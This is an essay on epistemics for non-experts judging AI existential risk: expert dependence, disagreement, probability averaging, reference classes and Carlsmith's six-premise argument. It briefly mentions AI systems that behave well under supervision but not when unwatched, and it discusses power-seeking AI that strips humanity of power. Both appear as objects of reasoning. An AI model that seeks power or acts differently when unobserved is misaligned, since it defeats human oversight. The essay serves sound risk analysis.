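P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever his guru X believes, he will agree with X whether X is right or wrong. Both probabilities of agreement are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence beyond X's own belief. The ratio is also 1 for a less devoted follower who agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right. Y adds evidence only if he is less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right, for instance because he ran his own experiment or looked for holes in X's reasoning.

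Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that an expert's followers can add support to her view even when they only repeat it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with the example of a weather forecaster. Her followers may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, so if sensible people who know her record rely on her, that is a further reason to believe her. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they can recognise good work in their field, so it matters which colleagues they chose to believe.

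Both philosophers are right, but about different followers. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett asks whether the novice could have predicted the agreement. If two forecasters disagree and she doesn't know which one a follower will pick, his choice can inform her. If he picks the correct forecaster 70% of the time, his choice multiplies her odds that the forecaster he picked is right by 70/30, or about 2.3. But if she already knows that he checked one forecaster's record and now repeats whatever that forecaster says, his agreement today adds nothing to what his approval had already told her. A thousand software engineers who follow an AI researcher because he is famous add very little to the evidence for his claims.

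Experts can also be dependent in this sense without having met. Barnett imagines one person who tells a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions who tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. If the head-watcher says female and the strut-watchers say male, an onlooker should give each answer about a 50% chance, because she could have predicted all the strut-watchers' answers from any one of them.

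Suppose ten experts expect a disaster from a new technology, all because of the same argument. Arguments of this kind convince them in 80% of cases where the conclusion is true and 20% of cases where it is false. Another ten experts have each studied the question separately and expect no disaster, but each is right only 60% of the time. A novice who starts out thinking a disaster is 50% likely can count these twenty opinions in several ways.

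| How she counts them | Credence in disaster |
|---|---|
| Ten heads against ten | 50% |
| All twenty as independent | over 99.99% |
| The shared argument once, the other ten separately | 6.5% |
| The same, with a 1% prior chance that the other ten also share a source | 58% |

The third row is correct if the novice is certain who depended on whom. The shared argument has a ratio of 4, however many people repeat it. Each independent expert has a ratio of only 1.5 in the opposite direction, but ten of them have a combined ratio of 1.5^10, or about 57.7.

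The last row shows how fragile that result is. Ten people who are each independently right 60% of the time will all be right only 0.6% of the time, so a single shared source that is right 60% of the time would explain their agreement far better. Even if the novice initially thought a common source was only 1% likely, the combined ratio of the ten falls from 57.7 to about 2.9. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence unless the reader has strong reason to think the signatories reached their views independently.

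Working separately isn't enough to make a group of experts reliable. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more trustworthy among experts who decide more independently. The proof assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, all their extra agreement must then be on false claims. If instead both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, the extra agreement must be on true claims, which makes agreement among dependent experts more trustworthy.

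Wright thinks independence is valuable because it widens the range of objections a claim has to survive. Ten identical experts who never speak to each other are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Two experts with different training may, by talking, rule out possibilities that neither could have ruled out alone. If an economist, a security engineer and a machine-learning researcher agree about AI after trying to refute each other, their agreement is better evidence than agreement among three colleagues from one laboratory.

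### Levy's objection

All this requires the novice to know who copied whom, and how critically. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that she can't know this, and that all five of Goldman's tests fail because applying them to a persistent dispute takes the expertise she lacks. Scientists constantly rely on each other's data and judgments about which ideas are dead ends. To answer a climate sceptic who blames the consensus on groupthink, the novice would have to know how much of this reliance is healthy in climate science.

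The other tests are no better. Well-prepared debaters can seem more convincing than real experts. Both sides may have impressive credentials, and both have interests at stake, since mainstream scientists also need grants and want prestige. Even track records may be in dispute. Whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm depends partly on how economic slumps affect health. Levy cites one study that links the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra deaths from cancer, and another indicating that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can hardly judge experts' predictions when researchers disagree about what happened.

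Levy thinks people on every side already use Goldman's tests, but only to extend the trust they have. Someone who distrusts universities, for example, looks for credentials from elsewhere instead of believing the professor. A person who starts with the wrong sources will go wrong however carefully she checks, so Levy would change the information environment around her rather than rely on her checking. When trade grew beyond what personal reputation could support, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulation. He wants equivalents for information that would spread reliable news more widely, make real experts easier to notice, and have widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He admits that governments or companies could abuse such measures.

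Levy is convincing about long disputes in which one side works hard to imitate expertise. But he wants a test that reliably identifies the expert a novice should believe, and a novice who only needs a probability can use a weaker one. A test that picks the better expert 55% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it should raise her confidence in the expert it picks from 50% to 55%. She must avoid tests that do worse than chance, as judging by polish may when one side hires the better speakers. She can also check some facts without judging any science, such as who pays an expert and whether he published a forecast before the event.

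Levy's positive advice, to "trust well", is less useful for a new technology. His main examples are climate change and vaccines, where universities, academies and journals overwhelmingly support one side. The novice has no such consensus to rely on when she asks whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Whoever builds Levy's institutions will also have to decide which sources are reliable, which is the novice's problem on a larger scale. She can still check simple facts about the experts, adjust her view a little for each, and keep substantial credence in both sides.

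### Who is an expert on something nobody has built?

An expert in Goldman's strong sense must have many true beliefs about the main questions in her field and the skill to answer new ones. In his weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly, whether or not her own conclusions are right. Several AI researchers are surely experts on AI's long-term social effects in the weak sense, but nobody can yet show that any of them is an expert in the strong sense.

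Coady's definition is easier to satisfy because it only requires someone to have much more accurate information than most people. Alexandra finds it too narrow, because calling someone an expert usually also implies that laypeople may act on the expert's word instead of their own reasons. When most people know almost nothing about a subject, someone can know far more than they do and still not know enough for laypeople to rely on them in this way.

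In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein considered when an expert's hunches deserve trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose snap decisions were often very good. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who forecast distant political events do not. They also noted that the same professional may have sound intuitions about one part of her job and poor ones about another.

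An engineer who trains AI models finds out fairly quickly whether a change improved them, so her hunches about the next change may be worth a lot. But nobody has watched a society adapt to machines more capable than its members, so a feeling of dread or calm about it isn't trained intuition, even in someone with thirty years in the field.

Experts also sometimes trespass, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne defines in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) as passing judgment in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. The chemist Linus Pauling did this when he promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne points out that many important questions belong to several fields at once. The effects of AI are a clear example. A programmer who assumes that governments won't react is trespassing, and so is an economist who assumes that AI systems will remain tools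 like earlier machines. Ballantyne accepts that skills sometimes carry over to a new field, but Levy observes that people may need knowledge of that field to tell whether they have.

Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts is trespassing in much the same way as an expert who makes claims outside her field. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also holds that the public is not equipped to settle expert disagreements. A reader can reduce both kinds of trespassing by asking each specialist only about her own part of the question. Hinton's view, for example, deserves more weight on when the technology will arrive than on what would follow.

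### Meeting in the middle

Experts also have to decide how to respond to each other. David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been equally accurate in the past. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

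Adam Elga's equal weight view is a general rule for disagreements. On this view, when you disagree with someone, your credence that you are right should be the probability you would have given, before working through the question, to being right if the two of you disagreed. That is 50% with a friend who is as good at such questions as you are, and 20% with an accountant who would be right in four out of five such disputes. You can't raise the figure by pointing to your own calculation, because that is what is in dispute.

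Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One expert reads it correctly and says 20%, while an equally able colleague misreads it and says 80%. If both split the difference, they end at 50%, and they would have ended there whatever the evidence supported. On Kelly's total evidence view, the evidence still counts alongside the two opinions, so the expert who read it correctly should stay closer to 20%. His critics reply that she can't tell that she is the one who read it correctly, since her colleague feels just as sure. Kelly accepts that many independent opinions can together outweigh a person's own reading of the evidence.

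The two views give nearly the same advice to a reader who can't assess the technical evidence. Barnett notes that almost everyone in this debate accepts other people's opinions as evidence when a person has nothing else to go on. Hubinger and LeCun have other evidence, and even the equal weight view may not lead them to agree. Elga observes that people who disagree about a large issue usually disagree about many connected ones, so neither regards the other as equally likely to be right. Two researchers who disagree about extinction may also disagree about how fast AI is improving and whether present methods can produce superhuman intelligence. Each then has reasons to think the other a poor judge, but a novice who can't assess those reasons can't use them to pick a side.

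Suppose she gives two experts equal weight, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 20%. She can average the probabilities (linear averaging) or take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1:999 and 1:4:

linear: (0.1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.05%

geometric: √(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 1/63, or a probability of about 1.6%

The linear average depends almost entirely on the larger figure. If the calmer expert had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the linear average would still be about 10%, but the geometric average would drop to 0.05%. The geometric average lies midway between the experts' odds in ratio terms. Their actual odds differ by a factor of about 250, so it is a factor of about 16 from each. If either expert says exactly zero, the geometric average is zero. For experts at 40% and 60%, both methods give 50%, so the choice matters mainly when someone gives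 a very small probability, as people often do about catastrophes.

Linear averaging suits a reader who thinks one of the experts has the right model of the technology but can't tell which. She then gives a 50% chance to the danger being 20%, which alone adds 10 percentage points to her estimate. Geometric averaging makes more sense if she thinks both experts are misreading the same evidence, one of them too high and the other too low by a similar factor. Neither method suits experts whose separate evidence supports the same conclusion, like the two doctors at 96% and 97%.

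The two methods also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose both experts agree that a test result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Their estimates rise to about 1% and 71%. With geometric averaging, the reader arrives at 14% whether she averages before or after the result. With linear averaging, she gets 53% if she updates her old average and 36% if she averages the experts' new figures. The linear figures differ because the result is also evidence for the alarmed expert's model, and a reader who gives the new figures equal weight ignores this.

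### How much should your own opinion count?

Neither average includes the reader's own view. In *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis argues that she should give it very little weight. In his view, she should imagine a panel of everyone at least as likely as she is to be right, including herself, and weight each member's opinion by how reliable that person is. If she has an argument that seems decisive, others have probably heard it and remained unconvinced. Showing that the experts are bad at their job doesn't justify giving her own view more weight, because she may be worse at it.

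*Trusting Expert Consensus* defends a narrower rule, that an overwhelming consensus should almost always outweigh any other evidence a non-expert thinks she has. Under this rule she can think for herself where experts are divided, whereas Lewis would have her defer to the divided panel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked this kind of modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was costing the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. A modest person would have assumed that he couldn't know better than a central bank. But the Bank's officials lost nothing personally by being wrong, and no outsider could profit by correcting them, as a trader can when a share price is wrong. The Bank later changed course, and Yudkowsky argues that the economy improved as he would have expected. He concludes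 that an amateur may sometimes spot an error that nobody gains by fixing.

In an earlier essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky also argues that once speakers have given their reasons, the quality of those reasons should matter more than who the speakers are.

Lewis has a good reply, which is that cranks reason the same way. They too can explain why the professionals have bad incentives, and a few hand-picked successes don't show how often people who reason like this are wrong. Yudkowsky also had economists on his side about Japan, so he was choosing between experts, which Levy says novices can't do reliably.

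Yudkowsky can answer that the modest person makes risky judgments too, since she has to decide who belongs on the panel. For the risk from AI, she might choose machine-learning researchers, economists or people with good forecasting records, and her choice may affect the answer more than anything the panel members say. Also, if everyone only deferred, there would be no opinions to defer to. Lewis proposes that each person keep two credences. The first reflects her own judgment of the matter, which she can argue for and investigate. The second also takes everyone else's view into account, and she uses it to decide how to bet.

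Yudkowsky's own test doesn't favour the amateur over the experts on the probability of extinction. Nobody can profit from correctly predicting extinction, so experts have little financial incentive to get the probability right. But an amateur who thinks she has found their mistake has no better incentive, and her own estimate will go uncorrected for just as long.

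## How strong the case for a startling claim must be

An amateur who forms her own estimate has to decide how much evidence a startling claim needs. David Hume gave the classic answer in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the witness was lying or mistaken. He would believe the witness only if false testimony would be a greater miracle than the event itself. The astronomer Carl Sagan later popularised a shorter rule, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

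Odds make both rules precise. If a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 100, the evidence raises the odds from 1:999 to 100:999, a credence of about 9%. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 999 to pass Hume's test, but evidence that fails the test can still be strong enough to justify a precaution.

### When strong evidence is available

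Mark Xu (2021) points out in *Strong Evidence is Common* that people encounter evidence every day with likelihood ratios much larger than the thousands. Perhaps one person in a million has his name. When he introduces himself, the listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". Her odds have gone from 1:1,000,000 to 20:1, so his three-second introduction had a likelihood ratio of 20 million.

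*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives a counterexample. Someone asks a man whether he is evil, and he says no. His denial has a likelihood ratio of less than 2, because nearly all evil people would also say no. By contrast, people who aren't called Mark Xu almost never give that name, because they have a million others to choose from. A warning that AI will cause a catastrophe is more like the man's denial, because many people would give it even if it were false.

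Forecasters can still get strong evidence when a well-tested theory connects what they observe now with what will happen. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%. Within a week, further observations had cut it to about 0.004%, a likelihood ratio of about 800 against an impact. Nobody has a comparable theory of how societies respond to new technologies, but some parts of a forecast about AI are easier to test. If a sceptic says that no machine will ever prove an important new theorem, one checked proof would refute her. That proof would be much weaker evidence about whether people will keep control of such machines.

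### Choosing a reference class

The likelihood ratio a claim needs depends on its prior, which for a new technology usually comes from a reference class. One example is the claim that the world will go through a change as large as the industrial revolution by the end of this century.

One possible reference class is past predictions of upheaval. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists technologies that people thought more dangerous than they were, including trains, bicycles and nuclear power. Because the list includes only false alarms, it can't show how often such predictions fail. A fair class would also include correct predictions, such as those made before 1945 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Even a complete list of past predictions of human extinction could contain only failures, because nobody would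 be left to record a correct one.

Another reference class is general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24, from the domestication of plants to the internet. If two of them, farming and steam power, changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution, the base rate for such a change is about 8%. This rate applies to AI only if AI belongs on the list, and it can't be used to estimate when the change would come.

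A third class is past jumps in the rate of economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the economy doubled about every 900 years after people took up farming, until industry brought much faster growth. That is one jump in roughly 10,000 years, which suggests a 1% chance per century. But the economy doubled only about 11 times in those years, which suggests a 1 in 11 chance per doubling. At 3% growth a year, today's economy doubles about four times a century, so the chance per century would be 1 − (10/11)^4, or about 32%.

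The 1% and 32% priors both come from a single event. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 32% needs a ratio of only about 2. Counting by doublings makes sense if larger economies produce more inventions, and counting by years makes sense if jumps depend on rare accidents. A reader who can't decide should work with both priors and see whether the evidence is strong enough that the choice doesn't matter.

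### Is this century special?

MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential ever, meaning that they can do more good with a given amount of money or effort than almost anyone else. His reference class is everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. He says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. The arguments that AI makes this century decisive are informal, and he doubts that they are millions of times stronger than a good trial.

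MacAskill also thinks the claim is "fishy", which is different from being improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet people rightly believe whatever order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Someone who concludes that she lives at the most important time in history should likewise suspect her reasoning, because people easily overrate what is happening around them. Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, called his own time "the one moment in ten thousand ages" when he urged the king to conquer the rest of China. The king then did so, so Li Si may have been right that the time was unusually important.

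MacAskill's earlier post quantifies this suspicion. If one in a hundred centuries that aren't decisive would still look decisive to the people living in them, then the fact that ours looks decisive can multiply the odds that it is by at most 100.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied to that post that MacAskill had chosen the wrong prior. He argued that the decisive century is more likely to come early, because an event such as extinction can happen only once and leaves later generations nothing to decide. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to put a number on this. It gives an event that has not happened in n centuries a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one.

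| Basis of the prior | Prior for this century | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Laplace's rule, 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 2,002 | 4.8% |
| Laplace's rule, 100 centuries since farming began | 1 in 102 | 50% |

Ord's objection is strong. Even on MacAskill's assumptions, people today are certainly early. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, so if a hundred trillion are still to come, everyone alive now is among roughly the first 0.1%. A random person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that early, but that is no reason for people today to doubt that they are. If early people tend to have more influence, being early alone removes much of the improbability of being unusually influential.

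Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2021 that the burden of proof is lighter than it looks, because this century is unusual on any view. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy larger than today's. Growth must therefore slow or stop fairly soon by historical standards. This makes it less plausible that the future will be much like the present, but it isn't evidence that AI will cause the change.

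MacAskill's prior covers only the chance of being unusually influential in a very long future, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. If humanity died out this century, there would be no such future, so a prior of 1 in 100 million for influence does not mean that the risk of extinction is equally small.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates a probability also has to assume that her argument is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg separate the two possibilities:

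P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so her estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

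A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

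The main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this they calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

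The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival was poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, a much lower upper limit than before. A flaw in a reassuring argument gives the reader less reason to feel reassured, but she still needs a separate estimate of the danger.

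The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got trapped inside the Earth and did no damage. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Having several such arguments makes the whole case less likely to be wrong, provided they don't share a mistake.

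According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability of disaster below 10^−40. The physics may imply that figure, but it can't be anyone's overall credence, because the physics could be wrong. If a disaster had even a one in a billion chance in that case, he would have to put the chance of an error below 10^−31 to keep his overall credence below 10^−40.

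The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. Simply insisting on a high value could make any activity look dangerous. They reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so. Similarly, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that someone who has misunderstood how a lottery works still has no reason to think the mistake favours one ticket holder over another. Doubt about an argument should raise a tiny estimate only if the outcome would be more likely if the argument were wrong.

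The same doubt lowers very high estimates. Consider an argument that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. A reader thinks the risk is 50% if the argument is sound and 0.5% if it isn't, and she gives it a 10% chance of being sound:

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0545

Her credence is about 5.5%, and more than 90% of that comes from the small chance that the argument is sound. If she cut that chance to 1%, her credence would fall to about 1%. It depends mostly on how far she trusts the argument, whereas in the collider case almost everything depended on what would happen if the argument was wrong. Finding a flaw in this argument should therefore reassure her a good deal.

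It should not lower her probability to zero, because other arguments could lead to the same conclusion. AI Impacts, a research group, lists ten arguments for existential risk from AI, with objections to each. It warns that many of the arguments describe the same scenario or use the same evidence. As with experts who share a source, a reader should therefore not count all ten separately.

### Long chains of premises

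An argument with several premises can fail at any of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith divides one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a credence conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
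| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six premises except the third and fifth is more likely than not, yet the conclusion has a credence of only about 5%. A persuasive writer can hide this by telling the steps as a story in which each event seems to follow naturally from the last. Forecasters with good records often distrust long arguments for this reason.

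Splitting a claim can also make it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who never assigns a probability above 90%, even to premises that are practically certain, would give an argument a 53% chance of being right if she split it into six such premises, but only 12% if she split it into twenty.

People also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of each later one. Suppose four safeguards must all fail for a disaster to happen, and there is a 50% chance that the government is careless. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if the government is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. That gives each safeguard a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying four of these gives about 6%. But if the first safeguard fails, the government is probably careless, which raises the second's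 chance of failing to 82%. The probability that all four fail is actually about 33%.

Carlsmith discusses both problems. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for this. As a check, he reduces the argument to three premises and again gets about 5%. This check is weak support because he was already used to the longer version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. Optimistic and pessimistic values for the six premises give results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

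His premises are most useful for locating disagreements. Two people whose estimates are 1% and 20% may find they disagree only about the third premise. They can then argue about how hard it is to build AI systems that don't seek power, instead of whether the world is going to end.

### Refusing to follow a convincing argument

In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recommends ignoring many of the arguments that you can neither refute nor bring yourself to believe. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only when he read other cranks, who were equally convincing but contradicted one another. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he couldn't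 judge arguments in this field and went back to trusting the professors.

If false arguments about ancient history convince Alexander as often as true ones, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not move him from his prior. He thinks most people are right to resist convincing arguments in this way, since otherwise any skilled talker could lead them into a fraud or a cult. He thinks doctors who ignore exciting new studies are often right too, because so many of those studies turn out to be wrong.

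People who never follow a strange argument can't discover that something everyone believes is false. Alexander admits this, but adds that people who do follow such arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists. Refusing to follow them also protects whatever beliefs a person starts with. He notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

Alexander's advice works less well for AI, where the newspaper reader has no expert consensus to fall back on. If she ignores every argument she can't evaluate, she must also ignore the reassuring ones, which leaves her with a prior that depends on her choice of reference class. Alexander also says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument was right. His reasoning doesn't support going that far, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a prior of 5% at 5%.

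### Checking one piece yourself

A reader can find out how well she judges arguments in a field by investigating one narrow question in it herself. Karnofsky describes this method in *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021). He estimates that 99% of his beliefs rest on trust, which he considers unavoidable, but he occasionally investigates a narrow question without trusting anyone until he can keep up with the experts on it.

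At GiveWell he investigated the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets save lives cheaply. The usual case rests on randomised trials, in which nets saved about 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. He read the review of those trials and many of the original studies. In some of them, staff had visited homes as often as every day to check that people were using the nets, which charities don't do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide since then. So he and his colleagues gathered data on present-day use and resistance and watched charities hand out nets. When someone told them that malaria fell wherever charities distributed nets, they found that some of the supporting data came from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria. The usual case held up fairly well, though he had more doubts than when he started. He says most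 of his investigations leave him much more doubtful.

Karnofsky checks one small part of a subject and looks for people who reason well about it. He cares more about whether they are thoughtful and respond to objections than whether they agree with him. He then gives their views on the rest of the subject more weight. This can go wrong if he has misunderstood the part he checked, or if a real expert on the subject hasn't studied that part.

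The newspaper reader could use the same method on a claim about AI. Suppose she is a tax adviser who has read that AI systems can now do professional work that takes people days. She thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true of her own work.

1. She turns the claim into one she can check, which is that a current system can handle most two-day cases in her office without a serious mistake.
2. She chooses ten finished cases that have never been public and removes the clients' names. Before testing anything, she writes down what she expects. If the claim is true, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the system will handle at least eight cases well. If it is false, she thinks the chance is 5%.
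3. She gives the system the same documents her office had. A colleague then grades its answers mixed in with the office's own, without knowing which are which.
4. If at least eight of the system's answers pass, the ratio is 70 divided by 5, or 14, and her credence rises from 20% to about 78%. If fewer pass, the ratio is 30 divided by 95, and it falls to about 7%.
5. She looks for ways the result could mislead her. Perhaps her instructions gave away the difficult point in each case, or the cases were unusually simple. She repeats the test with cases that a colleague has chosen.
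6. She goes back to what experts had published about such work before her test. Those who predicted the result for reasons that match what she saw get more weight on nearby questions, such as how soon AI will do other office work.

Because she wrote down her expectations first, she can't decide afterwards that whatever happened confirmed what she already felt. She also didn't have to accept anyone's authority on the question she tested. The test might still take her several weeks, so she could do this for only a few claims.

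The result should change her view of extinction much less than her view of tax work. Suppose her test, along with similar ones in other professions, persuaded her to raise the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 95%. If she kept his other figures, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 5.1% to 7.5%. She would need a different test to judge his third premise, such as one that checks whether AI systems that behave well under supervision still do so when there are signs that nobody is watching.

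## Expected future evidence and gut feelings

The tax adviser who tested an AI system on her old cases began at 20% and worked out beforehand that she would end at about 78% or 7%. By her own estimates, the system had an 18% chance of passing (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05). If she weights each final credence by its chance, she gets back to where she started:

0.18 × 78% + 0.82 × 7.3% ≈ 20%

Whatever evidence a person expects to receive, her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold afterward, each weighted by its probability. If she is at 20% but expects next year's news to leave her at 30% on average, she already has reason to be at 30%.

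This averaging rule limits how large a rise anyone can expect. Let c be her credence now, and p the chance that it will later be at least k times as high. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, her later credences average at least p × k × c. Since that average must equal c:

p × k × c ≤ c, and therefore p ≤ 1/k

Someone who gives disaster a 1% chance can think it at most 50% likely that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone who gives disaster a 99.99% chance gives survival 0.01%, so she can think it at most 1% likely that her estimate of survival will ever reach 1%.

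Large falls can be much more likely. A person at 5% can be about 96% sure that she will drop to 1%, as long as she would jump to 100% in the remaining cases. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a short forum post, reports a fall of this size in its writer's estimate of AI doom, based on "vibes". There may be reason to distrust the fall because it is based on vibes, but not because of its size.

### Worrying about a model before it exists

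Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied the rule to people who become more worried whenever a better AI model comes out, even though they had expected it to be better. His example was GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose a person is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and thinks disaster is 50% likely if it is and 10% likely if it isn't. Her credence in disaster should be:

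0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But she may be unable to picture such a model, so that the thought of it leaves her gut unmoved. She accepts that it would make things somewhat worse and puts disaster at 20% in that case:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

If meeting the model would in fact take her to 50%, her two answers don't fit together, and someone could exploit this. He asks her to agree now to sell him, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if disaster comes. The sale goes ahead only if the model turns out to be scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 by then, so she agrees. When the model arrives she values the ticket at $50 and has to part with it for $30. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting on such a bet.)

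The rule also applies to people who are waiting for experts. Suppose a sceptic says she will take the danger seriously once a leading journal publishes the case for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that within ten years, and it would raise her probability of the danger to 1%, her probability should already be 0.1% or higher.

Carlsmith found the same mistake in his own work. His 2021 report gave catastrophe by 2070 a 5% chance and gave the necessary AI systems a 65% chance of existing by then. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems exist. He was therefore predicting that when he saw perhaps billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average put the risk at about 8%. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he had expected to put the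 risk at 25%, for instance, his 65% would have implied an overall risk of at least 16%.

He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards. By the rule, he should have thought beforehand that such a change was no more than 50% likely. He accepts that new evidence might explain the change, but also that he may have been wrong in 2021.

### Changes you can see coming

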